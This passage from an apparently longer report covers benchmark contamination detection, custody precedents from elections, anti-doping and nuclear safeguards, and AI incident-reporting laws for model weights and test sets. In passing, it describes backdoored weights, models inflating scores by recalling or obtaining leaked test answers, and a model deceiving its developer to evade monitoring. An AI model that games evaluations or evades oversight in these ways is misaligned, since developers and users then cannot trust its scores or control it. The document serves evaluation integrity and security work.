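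*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect by removing tasks that its software flags as contaminated. The scores of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8% of their original value. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark, scores fell by up to 55.9%. The falls on SWE-bench Verified were largest for tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours, which suggests that models rely more on memory for harder tasks. But these figures depend on how accurately the software flags tasks. If it wrongly flags a task that a model solved honestly, removing the task still lowers the score. A model might also have solved some of the correctly flagged tasks without help, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when Anthropic blocked the leaked BrowseComp answers.

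In a more careful experiment, *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the tasks by rewording the descriptions, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the parts near the bug, while checking that the bug was still there. A class called `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A model should still be able to fix the bug if it understands the code, but will have trouble finding the place if it only remembers where the fix goes.

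Disguising the SWE-bench Verified tasks lowered four models' scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming lowered them the most. The disguise might have made the tasks harder, so the researchers also disguised tasks created after the models' release. Scores on those tasks held steady, although the models needed more steps. This contrast is the best evidence here that familiarity had raised the original scores, but the comparison is imperfect because the newer tasks come from a different benchmark.

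A model can be familiar with a project without having seen the answer to a test problem. A human programmer who has worked on Django for years would also be slower if somebody renamed everything in it. Whether this familiarity counts as contamination depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If a company wants to know how well a model will work on its private code, the score on disguised code is more relevant.

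Equal scores on older and newer SWE-bench tasks don't show whether most models now in use have memorised the fixes. These models were trained after the whole benchmark was public, so they could have seen all of the tasks or none of them. The comparison needs some bugs that people fixed after a model's training data ended, because a model that had memorised old fixes should then do better on the old bugs than on the new ones. This was a reasonable check in 2023. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the original SWE-bench paper's finding that "difficulty does not correlate with issue resolution date" to support the argument that exposure matters little.

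### Why recall needs a comparison group

Chen and colleagues also tested directly whether the models had memorized the tasks. Experts revealed a task's description a little at a time, without showing the code, and judged whether the model supplied details it hadn't been given. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests. The 18% is strong evidence of memorization, but the 65% also includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows the project might guess.

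Measuring how often models guess right requires asking them the same questions about bugs outside the benchmark. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% for outside tasks. But the outside tasks came from other projects, which the models' training data may have covered less well.

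Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, compared each benchmark task with a similar bug from the same project. About 30% of the descriptions in both groups contained the name or path of a file to be changed, so they removed every pair in which either description did, leaving 100 pairs. GPT-4.1's three guesses included a right file for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others, so most of the accuracy that looked like memory of the benchmark also appeared on tasks outside it. The 10-point gap had a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +23, so the experiment was too small to show whether GPT-4.1 remembered the benchmark tasks. The comparison bugs were also public, so the model may have seen both groups.

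### Marker strings, order tests and word probabilities

Other methods look for exposure without comparing scores on two sets of problems.

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a long random sequence that test creators put in their files. A model developer can search its training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly on these strings and protecting published test files with passwords. An outsider can also ask a finished model to complete the string. If it succeeds, it almost certainly trained on something that contained the string, but that might have been a web page about the test with none of the questions on it. If it fails, that is very weak evidence that it hasn't seen the questions, because somebody may have copied them without the string, or the model may have learned them without memorising the string exactly.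 A marker also couldn't have protected SWE-bench, because the bug fixes were public before anyone turned them into a test.

An order test depends on the problems in a file being in an arbitrary order, as they usually are. A model that trained on the file may assign its text a higher probability in the published order than in any other. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole file in that order and in, say, 99 random ones. If the model never trained on the file, the published order has only a one in 100 chance of ranking first. This keeps false alarms rare, but only if the order really was arbitrary. If the problems were sorted by topic, a model that had never trained on them might still assign the published order a higher probability. The test can also miss a leak if the developer shuffled the problems before training, or if the model trained on them one at a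 time from online discussions.

Membership tests ask whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest ones measure how well the model predicts it. Zhang and colleagues used the average log-probability per character,

(1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

where *c* is the number of characters and each *x*ᵢ is one token. A higher value means that the model finds the text less surprising, perhaps because it has seen it before. But some texts are easy to predict for anyone, and some models predict all text better than others do.

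Across the models in the GSM1k experiment, this measure had only a modest correlation with the drop in scores (0.36), and it was wrong in both directions. The Llemma models assigned GSM8k very high probability, and their public training data contained a few of its problems, but their scores barely dropped on the new test. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned GSM8k relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned about the solutions indirectly, from a second model that graded its reasoning during training. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22B had the highest and lowest values of all, but their scores dropped by similar amounts.

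Outsiders often can't run order or membership tests because, as *Cross-Context Verification* notes, the probabilities these tests need aren't available for most models that companies offer only through an online service. Testers can instead check whether a model writes out the known solution, but software that looks for matches is unreliable. When Yang and colleagues compared such a program with human judgement, it flagged three answers, only one of which was among the five that people recognised as reproducing the real fix. *SWE Atlas* found little overlap between agents' code and the original fixes on its own benchmark, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination, since a model could remember the idea of a fix and write different code for it.

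### How many held-back problems a comparison needs

Suppose that a stranger saw 250 problems of a sealed test and that its keeper had stored another 50, equally difficult, somewhere else. A model trained since then scores close to 50% on both groups. If *p* is the underlying score and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of problems, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)) = √(0.25 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.077

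or about 7.7 points. Chance alone will produce a gap of up to about twice that in 95% of comparisons. If the model scores 60% on the exposed problems and 50% on the others, it may look as if it has seen the answers, but a gap below about 15 points proves nothing.

It doesn't prove the test is safe either. The last column below shows how often the comparison would detect a leak that raised the score by 10 points.

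| Exposed problems | Held-back problems | Standard error | Gap needed | Chance of detecting a 10-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 7.7 points | 15 points | 25% |
| 250 | 250 | 4.5 points | 9 points | 61% |
| 250 | 1,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points | 81% |

With 50 held-back problems, the check misses such a leak 75% of the time. A keeper who thought there was a 20% chance of a leak, and then found no significant gap, should still put the chance at about 16%.

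The precision of the comparison depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Even with an unlimited number of exposed problems, 50 held-back ones would leave a standard error of 7.1 points. To detect a gap of five points, the keeper would need about 770 problems in each group. GSM1k was large enough for this, with a standard error of about two points, but FrontierMath's lower-tier holdout, with 53 problems, was too small. Running the model several times on each problem averages out some of the random variation in its answers, but it can't correct for one group happening to contain easier problems.

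*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Which defences each kind of contamination defeats

Keeping a test secret stops only one kind of contamination. Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by the defences it can get past:

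| Type | How the answer reaches the model | A defence that fails | A defence that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model trains on the test item | Word-matching filters, if the item is reworded | Keeping the item secret |
| Derivative | The model trains on the document behind the item | Keeping the item secret | Checking sources, or combining several in one item |
| Temporal | The model trains on later news that gives the outcome | Checking sources | Asking about events after the training data ends |
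| Distributional | The model trains on many problems of the same pattern | Writing new items in the old pattern | Changing names, numbers and wording, then comparing scores |
| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test | Any control on training data | Isolating the test and reviewing transcripts |

The table also shows a limit of the GSM1k method. Scale's annotators imitated GSM8k as closely as they could, so a model trained on thousands of similar problems would do well on both tests. The comparison can detect memorization of particular problems, but it could easily miss distributional contamination.

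The scheme isn't easy to apply yet. When two outside coders used it on published evaluations, they often disagreed about whether the acquired type was relevant. None of the 38 documents in the final count dealt with all five types.

### Open routes and "unknown" entries

Yang and colleagues use a simpler scheme with three routes: training on the material, finding it during the test, and leaks through the software that runs the test. They grade each route by the evidence:

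- **Open:** every observable condition for the leak is present, or somebody has confirmed a leak.
- **Partial:** the evidence supports at least one of the conditions but not the whole route.
- **Closed:** there is complete evidence that the route was blocked.
- **Unknown:** the evidence doesn't point either way.

The researchers applied this to nine set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on public benchmarks. Of the 27 grades, 11 were open, 13 partial and three unknown. None was closed, because a missing log never counts as evidence that nothing happened. But they confirmed leaks in only four of the nine set-ups, all through the test software. In seven set-ups an agent could have looked up answers during the test, but the researchers could not establish that any had.

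An open route to test material shows that a leak was possible. For a leak during training to raise a score, the developer must also have collected the material and failed to filter it out, and the model must have learned something from it that it couldn't have worked out without it. The Llemma models show that a score can stay accurate even after some test problems have entered the training data. Yang and colleagues searched the web for 20 SWE-bench tasks, and seven of their 40 queries led directly to solution material. That is a good reason to block web access during the test, but it doesn't show that any agent ran such a search.

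If an entry is "unknown", the published score should still stand as a record of how many questions the model answered correctly, but the entry should not count as evidence of either ability or cheating. Angulo and colleagues want publishers to give a reason for each "unknown", and the next step depends on that reason. If nobody checked, the publisher can usually still do so, for example by reading the transcripts or testing the model on altered versions of the problems. If the developer knows but keeps the information confidential, it could show its records to an auditor. If nobody can find out, the only remedy is a new test.

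How much an "unknown" matters also depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. A hospital choosing a model for its high score on a medical test needs to know whether exposure produced that score. A safety team may instead take a low score as evidence that a model can't design a weapon. Seeing the answers should only have helped the model, so if it was trying to do well, the leak gives the team little reason to discard the result.

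## Who must prove what: voting machines, doping samples and nuclear material

Election officials, sports tribunals and nuclear inspectors have different rules for deciding whether to trust an object when evidence is missing. Some American election officials retire a voting machine after a break in custody even if nobody has shown that it was altered. Sports tribunals begin by trusting the laboratory that kept a urine sample. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, measures the material again.

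### Voting machines replaced without proof of tampering

After the 2020 US presidential election, outsiders gained access to voting equipment in several counties, often while looking for evidence of fraud. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the state senate subpoenaed the equipment and handed it to a private company, Cyber Ninjas. Katie Hobbs, then Arizona's secretary of state and chief election official, wrote to the county urging officials never to use those machines in an election again (Hobbs, 2021, *Subpoenaed Election Equipment*).

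Hobbs argued that nobody could find out whether Cyber Ninjas had changed anything, without claiming that it had. The company had not let her observers stay with the equipment throughout and had provided no continuous, clear video of the place where it kept the machines. An accredited laboratory could examine them at considerable cost, but it might miss something, so officials generally don't return machines to service even after such an examination. Hobbs wrote that the experts her office consulted, including some at CISA, unanimously advised against reuse. Talking Points Memo's *AZ SoS Says Maricopa Election Equipment Shouldn’t Be Used Again* reports that a CISA spokesperson called replacement the safest practice once the chain of custody has been compromised.

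The letter applied only to the machines the county had handed over. Other machines of the same model stayed certified, because the doubt was about what had happened to the ones handed over, not about the model's design.

Maricopa County agreed not to reuse the equipment, according to ABC15's *Maricopa County won't re-use subpoenaed ballot counters*. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona election audit* reported that the county was paying $6.1 million to lease its machines for three years, which gives an idea of the sums involved, though it isn't the replacement cost. The county had lost custody because it had to obey a subpoena.

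In Fulton County, Pennsylvania, where voters cast about 8,000 ballots in 2020, two county commissioners invited a software company, Wake TSI, to inspect the election equipment. The company copied the hard drives of election computers and two thumb drives used to transfer results. The county's elections director said that the company had agreed not to "disturb or manipulate" any equipment and that county staff had watched it at all times, according to WITF's *Pennsylvania decertifies Fulton County’s voting system after audit* (2021).

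The Pennsylvania Department of State (2021) decertified the county's voting system in July 2021. Its letter to the county said that neither the county, nor the manufacturer, Dominion Voting Systems, nor the department could verify that the affected parts were safe. The letter describes only copying, but someone who can connect a copying tool to a computer may also be able to change what is on it, and the department was unwilling to rely on the county's own watchers to rule that out.

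### Mesa County and the burden on the clerk

In Mesa County, Colorado, the office responsible for the voting machines itself broke custody of them. In May 2021 the state was due to install a "trusted build" there, a fresh copy of the voting software from write-once disks. According to Mesa County District Court's *Order Re* (2021), the deputy county clerk had the election department's cameras turned off about a week beforehand. The county clerk, Tina Peters, then authorised an outsider to copy voting equipment before and after the installation, and introduced him to state staff as an administrative assistant. Someone also photographed passwords on a state employee's laptop, and the passwords later appeared on social media.

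In August, the Colorado Secretary of State (2021) announced that the clerk's office "must prove that chain of custody remains intact" and that nobody had gained unauthorised access, or the state would decertify the equipment. This is a presumption of compromise, with the burden of persuasion on the keeper.

State inspectors examined nine computers and found two wrong settings on the server. One turned off secure boot, which is meant to stop a computer from starting with unapproved software, and the other allowed the server to start from an optical disc. Together they created a weakness that someone with physical access could exploit. The court order doesn't say who changed the settings or whether anybody exploited them. Two days after the inspection, the state barred 41 devices, according to Denver7's *Colorado Sec. of State prohibits use of 41 components of Mesa County* (2021).

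The secretary of state also asked the court to keep Peters and her deputy from running the November election. On that request, Colorado law placed the burden of proof on the secretary and the voter who had joined her in bringing the case, whereas the clerk had to prove that the machines were trustworthy. The difference seems fair, because withdrawing a machine costs money, but removing an official from her duties without proof could seriously harm an innocent person.

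Replacing the machines was cheap. Denver7's *Mesa County commissioners vote to stay with Dominion* put the two-year cost at about $194,000 with the existing supplier and more than $570,000 with a competitor. The old contract would have cost $179,300 over the same two years, according to figures in The Durango Herald, so replacement added roughly $15,000, not counting staff time. If a corrupted machine could cause $10 million of damage in a disputed election, replacement would make sense whenever the chance of tampering was above 0.15%.

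### Fulton County asks for an examination first

Fulton County sued in August 2021. It argued that the state should have re-examined the machines before decertifying them, and given the county a chance to appeal before the decision took effect, according to WITF's *Pennsylvania county sues over decertified voting system* (2021). The county believed that the machines would have passed. Its argument would have required the state to find something wrong with them.

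No court decided that point, largely because of what the county did next. In July 2022, it let another company, Speckin Forensics, examine the machines, violating an order from Pennsylvania's Supreme Court. The court held the county in contempt, and the machines went to a neutral escrow agent. By then the county said it would never use them again. The state's Commonwealth Court therefore dismissed the demand for a re-examination as moot in December 2024, in *County of Fulton v. Secretary of the Commonwealth* (Cohn Jubelirer, 2024).

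The state also argued for dismissal on a second ground, that after Speckin's more intrusive inspection nobody could establish what condition Wake TSI had left the machines in. The court did not rely on this argument, but the concern is sensible. Anyone who keeps a suspect object and lets people examine it informally may destroy the evidence needed to clear it.

A court-appointed fact-finder had recommended a harsher penalty for the county's conduct. If the effect of any inspection on the machines became relevant, the court would have resolved that question in the state's favour, and no evidence could have rebutted the finding. The Supreme Court declined to impose this penalty.

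The Commonwealth Court ruled that the state could forbid outside access to voting machines and decertify the machines of a county that allowed it. WHYY's *Court sides with state over Pennsylvania county’s handling of voting machines* reports that the vote was 6–1. The majority reasoned that the state had certified the system on condition that counties protected its chain of custody, so a machine handled in breach of that condition was no longer in a certified state, even if it still worked perfectly. Under this ruling, certification depends partly on how a machine has been handled.

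The state did not have to pay for replacements either, because its authority to borrow money for that purpose had expired at the end of 2020. Judge Patricia McCullough dissented, objecting that the state had issued its ban on outside access months after the Wake TSI inspection and had decertified the machines without examining them. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania affirmed the lower court's order in December 2025 in *County of Fulton, Aplts v. Sec. of Com*. McCullough's first objection is the stronger one for other fields, because a keeper can prepare for a presumption by keeping better logs or a spare copy only if it knows about the presumption before the access happens.

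### Doping samples and the laboratory's presumption

Sport begins from the opposite assumption. Article 3.2.2 of the World Anti-Doping Code (2021 edition) presumes that accredited laboratories followed the international standard when they analysed and stored a sample. A dispute over a positive test then proceeds in steps:

1. The anti-doping organisation presents the laboratory's result. It must prove the offence to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the hearing panel, a standard between the balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt.
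2. The athlete can rebut the presumption by showing that the laboratory departed from the standard in a way that could reasonably have caused the result. The balance of probability is enough for this.
3. If the athlete succeeds, the organisation must prove that the departure did not cause the result.
4. If it can't, it can no longer rely on the result.

Iñigo Landaluze's case shows how much can depend on the third step. The Spanish cyclist tested positive for testosterone in 2005 at the Dauphiné Libéré, a French race he won. An athlete's urine goes into two bottles, and the laboratory can open the second to confirm what it found in the first. The standard then in force required a different analyst for the second bottle, but the same person had worked on both. The Spanish federation cleared Landaluze, and the International Cycling Union appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

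The court dismissed the appeal in December 2006. Landaluze had shown a departure, and the union failed to prove that the departure had not caused the positive result. He didn't have to show that the analyst had made a mistake or that his urine was clean.

At the time, any departure from the laboratory standard shifted the burden of proof. The 2009 edition of the Code also required the athlete to show that the departure could reasonably have caused the result. A cyclist in the same position today would have to explain how using one analyst might have produced a false positive, perhaps through a repeated error. Without this requirement, an athlete could overturn a sound result by finding a missing signature.

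A similar rule covers the collection of samples, and it helped the Jamaican sprinter Veronica Campbell-Brown, who tested positive for a diuretic in 2013. She had not produced enough urine at first, and officials failed to seal the partial sample while they waited for more. The Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted that contamination during this gap could reasonably have caused the result, and it cleared her because the athletics authorities could not rule that out. Her case resembles that of a model file left open to strangers for a weekend, except that in her case the doubt counted against the party relying on the sample as evidence.

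Trusting the laboratory is reasonable only because there are other safeguards. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) tests accredited laboratories with samples whose contents it knows, and athletes can request the records of their own analysis. Even so, trusting the laboratory works badly when it is dishonest. The law professor Richard McLaren, who investigated for WADA, found that staff at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi passed supposedly tamper-proof bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall at night so that accomplices could replace the urine.

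Proof of that scheme didn't establish what had happened to every bottle. In 2018, the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 of 39 Russian athletes who had appealed against their punishments, because it found too little evidence against them individually. The court needed evidence about each athlete because it was deciding whether to punish them. If 39 voting machines had been stored in that building, an election official could easily have retired them all without proof that each one had been tampered with.

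### What a new measurement can restore

The IAEA uses cameras and seals to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken basis for believing that nuclear material is still what inspectors last found it to be. A break in custody ends that continuity. One long-used type of seal was a small metal cap with unique marks inside. The agency recorded the marks before using the cap and compared them afterwards to detect a substitute.

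If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors can no longer rely on their earlier measurement of the nuclear material. They may have to count the items again, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They don't conclude from a broken seal alone that somebody took the material.

In 2003, IAEA inspectors had to take a new inventory of a uranium store near Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site. They had left the country shortly before the invasion in March, and looters then broke into the store. When the inspectors returned in June, they accounted for most of the material. The IAEA estimated that at least 10 kilograms of uranium compounds might have been dispersed, which it did not consider a serious proliferation concern. The inspectors could not determine from the new inventory who had taken the missing material or where it had gone.

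Measurements help even less when the question is about the past. In 1994, North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon without preserving information about their positions. The IAEA had wanted to set aside selected rods whose positions were known, because these could reveal whether North Korea had secretly removed fuel earlier to extract plutonium. North Korea refused, so inspectors could still measure the rods but had lost a way to reconstruct the reactor's history.

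Measurements also have errors. Suppose a store should contain 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and a new measurement has a standard error of 5 kilograms. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors would raise an alarm only if at least about 8.2 kilograms seemed to be missing. They would then miss a theft of 8 kilograms about half the time, and the IAEA treats that amount as potentially enough for a bomb. This is one reason to use seals even when inspectors can measure the material again.

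| Object | Starting position | What can change it | Result if the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting machines in Mesa County | Suspect after the breach | The clerk's office proves that custody stayed intact | The state withdraws the machines |
| Sample in an accredited laboratory | The laboratory followed the rules | The athlete shows a departure that could have caused the result | The result stands unless the athlete has shifted the burden |
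| Nuclear material whose seal has failed | The earlier measurement no longer suffices | Inspectors measure again | The agency cannot confirm the inventory |

### Arguments over presuming compromise

The best reason to put the burden of proof on the keeper is that the keeper usually controls the evidence. In Mesa County, the clerk's office had the cameras turned off. If the state had needed to prove tampering before it could withdraw the machines, the missing video would have helped the office that caused the gap. An AI developer similarly holds the access logs for its weights and can decide how much of them to show. Under a presumption of compromise, a developer that can't produce the logs bears the consequences.

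Proof of tampering may also come only after the harm is done. A backdoor can pass acceptance tests, and a corrupted voting machine might work normally until election day. But almost any object could contain a hidden fault, so this argument needs a limit. Evidence of unmonitored access provides one by giving a reason to suspect a particular model rather than all models.

If access alone is enough to disqualify an object, an intruder can destroy its value without altering it. A hostile group that proved it had spent an hour alone with a county's voting machines could force the county to replace them shortly before an election. Similarly, an extortionist could prove that he had write access to a developer's only copy of a model. If retraining costs $300 million, he might make a credible threat without changing any weights.

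Some owners could also never rebut the presumption, even if the access had been innocent. Hobbs said there was no way to fully restore confidence in Maricopa County's machines, so the presumption in practice required replacing them. That may be acceptable when replacement costs a county an extra $15,000, but it is much harder to justify when a small company would have to abandon its only model.

A quick, decisive test weakens both objections. Suppose the developer has a trusted digest of the weights. Even if tampering seemed as likely as not, finding that the file matches the digest would reduce the chance to about 0.1%, given the 0.1% miss rate assumed earlier. The extortionist would gain almost nothing by touching the file, and the owner would need only a few minutes to rebut a presumption that would otherwise be ruinous.

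The owner's earlier choices also matter. A developer that could have stored a digest elsewhere at almost no cost has little reason to complain when it can't prove that its weights are intact, but someone who received the model from a publisher that never issued digests has more. In either case, someone the other side trusts should be able to repeat the test. Otherwise, the two sides will dispute whether the owner ran it honestly.

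No comparable test shows whether someone has read a file, so both objections still largely apply to sealed evaluation sets. A rival could make a $2 million test unusable by proving that he had seen the questions for a minute. The threshold in the anti-doping rules would partly solve this. A critic would have to show a departure from custody that could reasonably have affected the score, such as a route by which the questions could have reached the model's developer. The CyberGym file that agents copied into OpenAI's research environment would meet that threshold for an OpenAI model, but a burglary with no known connection to any developer might not.

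Under this threshold, some real leaks would go unchallenged, because test keepers often can't trace where copied questions went. Keepers could also limit the damage by dividing the questions among separate systems. If a keeper split 500 questions evenly among five systems, one intrusion would normally expose only 100 of them.

### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

Like voting software, weights can be changed in small ways that do serious harm and are hard to see. Both can also have a trusted copy, such as Colorado's trusted build for voting software. But a voting machine also has hardware and settings, and state inspectors found the wrong settings in Mesa County more than two months after the installation. Weights are only numbers, so a developer can check them on a clean computer without deciding whether the original computer is safe. The original computer is much more like a voting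 machine, and replacing or rebuilding it may be sensible even when the weights match the trusted copy.

The comparison with uranium works well for detecting changes but badly for detecting theft. Comparing digests is practically exact, unlike remeasuring uranium. But stealing uranium reduces the amount in the store, whereas weights can be stolen by copying, which leaves the original file complete.

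Training records are more like the North Korean fuel rods. If an intruder scrambles the data order and deletes the checkpoints, a developer can still measure the final weights but may not be able to work out how training produced them.

A sealed test set has no close counterpart among these objects, because its value depends on whether its contents have already reached people or models. The nearest is the set of passwords from Mesa County. Once they were online, no inspection of the machines could make them secret again. But a county can choose new passwords in an afternoon, while replacing the questions in a research-level mathematics test may take months.

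Doping cases also suggest judging the object separately from the people connected with it. A laboratory could stop using a benchmark whose custody had failed, to protect future measurements, while still requiring evidence before accusing a developer of training on the answers. Such an accusation could damage a company's reputation, and an "unknown" custody record is a poor basis for it.

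## What AI laws, security standards and testing contracts require

AI developers face no rule like the one Colorado applied to Mesa County's voting machines, which treated them as suspect until the clerk proved otherwise. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules for powerful AI models that address unauthorised access to weights, but none of these rules appears to presume that weights or test questions are compromised after unmonitored access. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because a developer that signs it may have to reassess a model after an incident that harmed nobody.

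### In California and New York, an incident needs an injury

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). One covers accessing, changing or exfiltrating (copying out) model weights without authorisation, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury".

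A developer that discovers a stranger had write access to its weights for a weekend therefore does not have to report anything under this heading. Even if it finds a backdoor, it has no duty to report the backdoor until somebody gets hurt. A backdoored model might, for example, write flawed hospital software that injures a patient a year later. The developer would then have to connect the injury to the altered weights, using evidence that the reporting rules never required it to collect.

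Only one of the four kinds of incident requires no actual harm, and it involves a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. An AI agent that falsified the record of its own access might trigger a report under this rule, but a human intruder who did the same would not.

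New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has the same wording on weights (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*). An earlier text, published by the New York State Senate, was broader. It covered unauthorised access to weights that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no one had been injured. A discovered backdoor could have met that standard, but access that left no sign of what the intruder did might not have. New York then amended the act to bring it closer to California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

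The two states also start their reporting deadlines at different points. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives them 72 hours from determining that one has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. New York's rule is better for hidden tampering, because under California's a developer could delay discovery for months by not investigating. But the reasonable belief must still cover every part of the definition of an incident, including the injury.

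Neither state's reporting rules require the developer to retest the model. California requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, so a developer could file a complete report without checking the weights.

Developers can take on stricter duties themselves. Both laws require large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. A developer could satisfy this requirement by describing access controls such as passwords and locks. But if it also promised to compare its weights with a trusted copy within a day of any unmonitored access, failing to do so would break the law. New York's attorney general could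 seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### In the EU, suspicion is enough

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can meet these obligations by following a voluntary code of practice or in other ways, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026.

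The code's security rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, set a much lower threshold for reporting than the American laws. They define exfiltration of weights as "access or transfer" from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor, so unauthorised access might count even if nothing was copied. Under the code, exfiltration is a serious cybersecurity breach, which a developer must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved.

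The wording is awkward for an ordinary theft because it applies when the model's involvement led to the breach, and a model doesn't cause its own theft. The reference to unauthorised actors suggests that the drafters meant to include human thieves anyway. The definition also covers a model's "associated assets" without defining them, so it is unclear whether it includes training records or test sets.

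| Rules | When the clock starts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | The developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | The developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
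| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 5 days | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU code requires the developer to investigate the causes and effects of a serious incident. If the developer lacks some of the required information, it must say so in its report. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

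The code also contains something close to a duty to retest. Before releasing a model, the developer must give the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. If the developer later has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification, it must repeat the full risk assessment and update the report. A serious incident or a near miss can provide such grounds.

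The developer does not have to repeat parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. If a stranger had access to the weights for a weekend and the digest of the weights still matches that of a trusted copy, the developer can reasonably argue that its earlier test results apply. Without a trusted copy, the developer would have a much weaker argument and might have to run the tests again.

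This falls short of a presumption of compromise because the developer initially judges whether the grounds are reasonable. But its report must list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If the developer listed unmonitored write access to the weights and such access then occurred, it could hardly deny that it had grounds for a new assessment.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in the most heavily regulated group, though the developer can contest this. Lawmakers could write a similar rule presuming that weights were altered during unmonitored access, with a matching digest as one way to rebut it.

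The code's specific security measures deal mainly with theft. Developers must keep a register of everywhere they store unreleased weights, encrypt the weights and limit access to them. The register would also help after an intrusion, since OpenAI was still shutting down another checkpoint of its research model on July 29. To reduce the risk of sabotage, the code requires developers to check training data for signs of tampering, but not to keep a trusted digest of the finished weights.

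A model is exempt from these security measures if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. It makes much less sense for tampering, because a backdoor in a bank's model can do just as much damage when better models are available for free.

The code lists keeping test data out of training as an example of good practice, but has no rule for handling a leak. A leak could still require a new assessment if it made the old one materially inaccurate. The code also forbids developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without express permission. This rule covers evaluations of serious risks, not mathematical ability, but a similar promise from OpenAI would have helped Epoch when it entered its held-back mathematics problems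 on the ChatGPT website.

### What the Illinois audits could check

Illinois enacted an AI safety law in 2026 whose main requirements are substantially the same as those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An incident involving weights therefore probably has to injure someone for the Illinois law to cover it, too.

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to undergo annual audits by independent third parties, a requirement that California and New York don't have. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the audits examine model risks and the measures that reduce them. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report,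 and the state can request the full report.

Auditors will assess whether developers comply with the law, according to Wilson Sonsini. A developer's framework must cover the protection of weights, so an auditor could check whether the developer did what it promised. How closely the auditor examines the weights will probably depend on what the developer promised and on auditing standards.

An annual comparison of digests would miss any change that was reversed before the audit. An intruder could alter a model in February and restore the original in November, and the digests would still match in December. To detect this, the auditor would need logs showing which version the developer had served to customers in between.

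The audits could still give developers a trusted record of their weights with very little extra work. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. If the auditor recorded each model's digest in the report and kept a copy, an intruder in the developer's network couldn't change both copies. After any later intrusion, the developer could check its weights against the auditor's dated digest.

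Other states may pass similar laws. In July 2026, a member of the New York State Assembly proposed a bill on third-party verification of developers' compliance (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### Regular checks and the people who approve them

RAND advises developers to "regularly verify and validate the integrity of model weights" with hashes, checksums and digital signatures. It also recommends regular backups in secure locations and a central inventory of models in service. It doesn't specify how often to check the weights or what to do after an intrusion.

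The interval between checks determines how much output a developer must review when one fails. Suppose a developer checks its weights on the last day of each month, and the June check fails after the May check passed. The alteration must have happened in June, so the developer has at most a month of the model's output to review. With annual checks, it might have to review a year of output. Hashing even a large model takes minutes, so daily checks would take very little effort.

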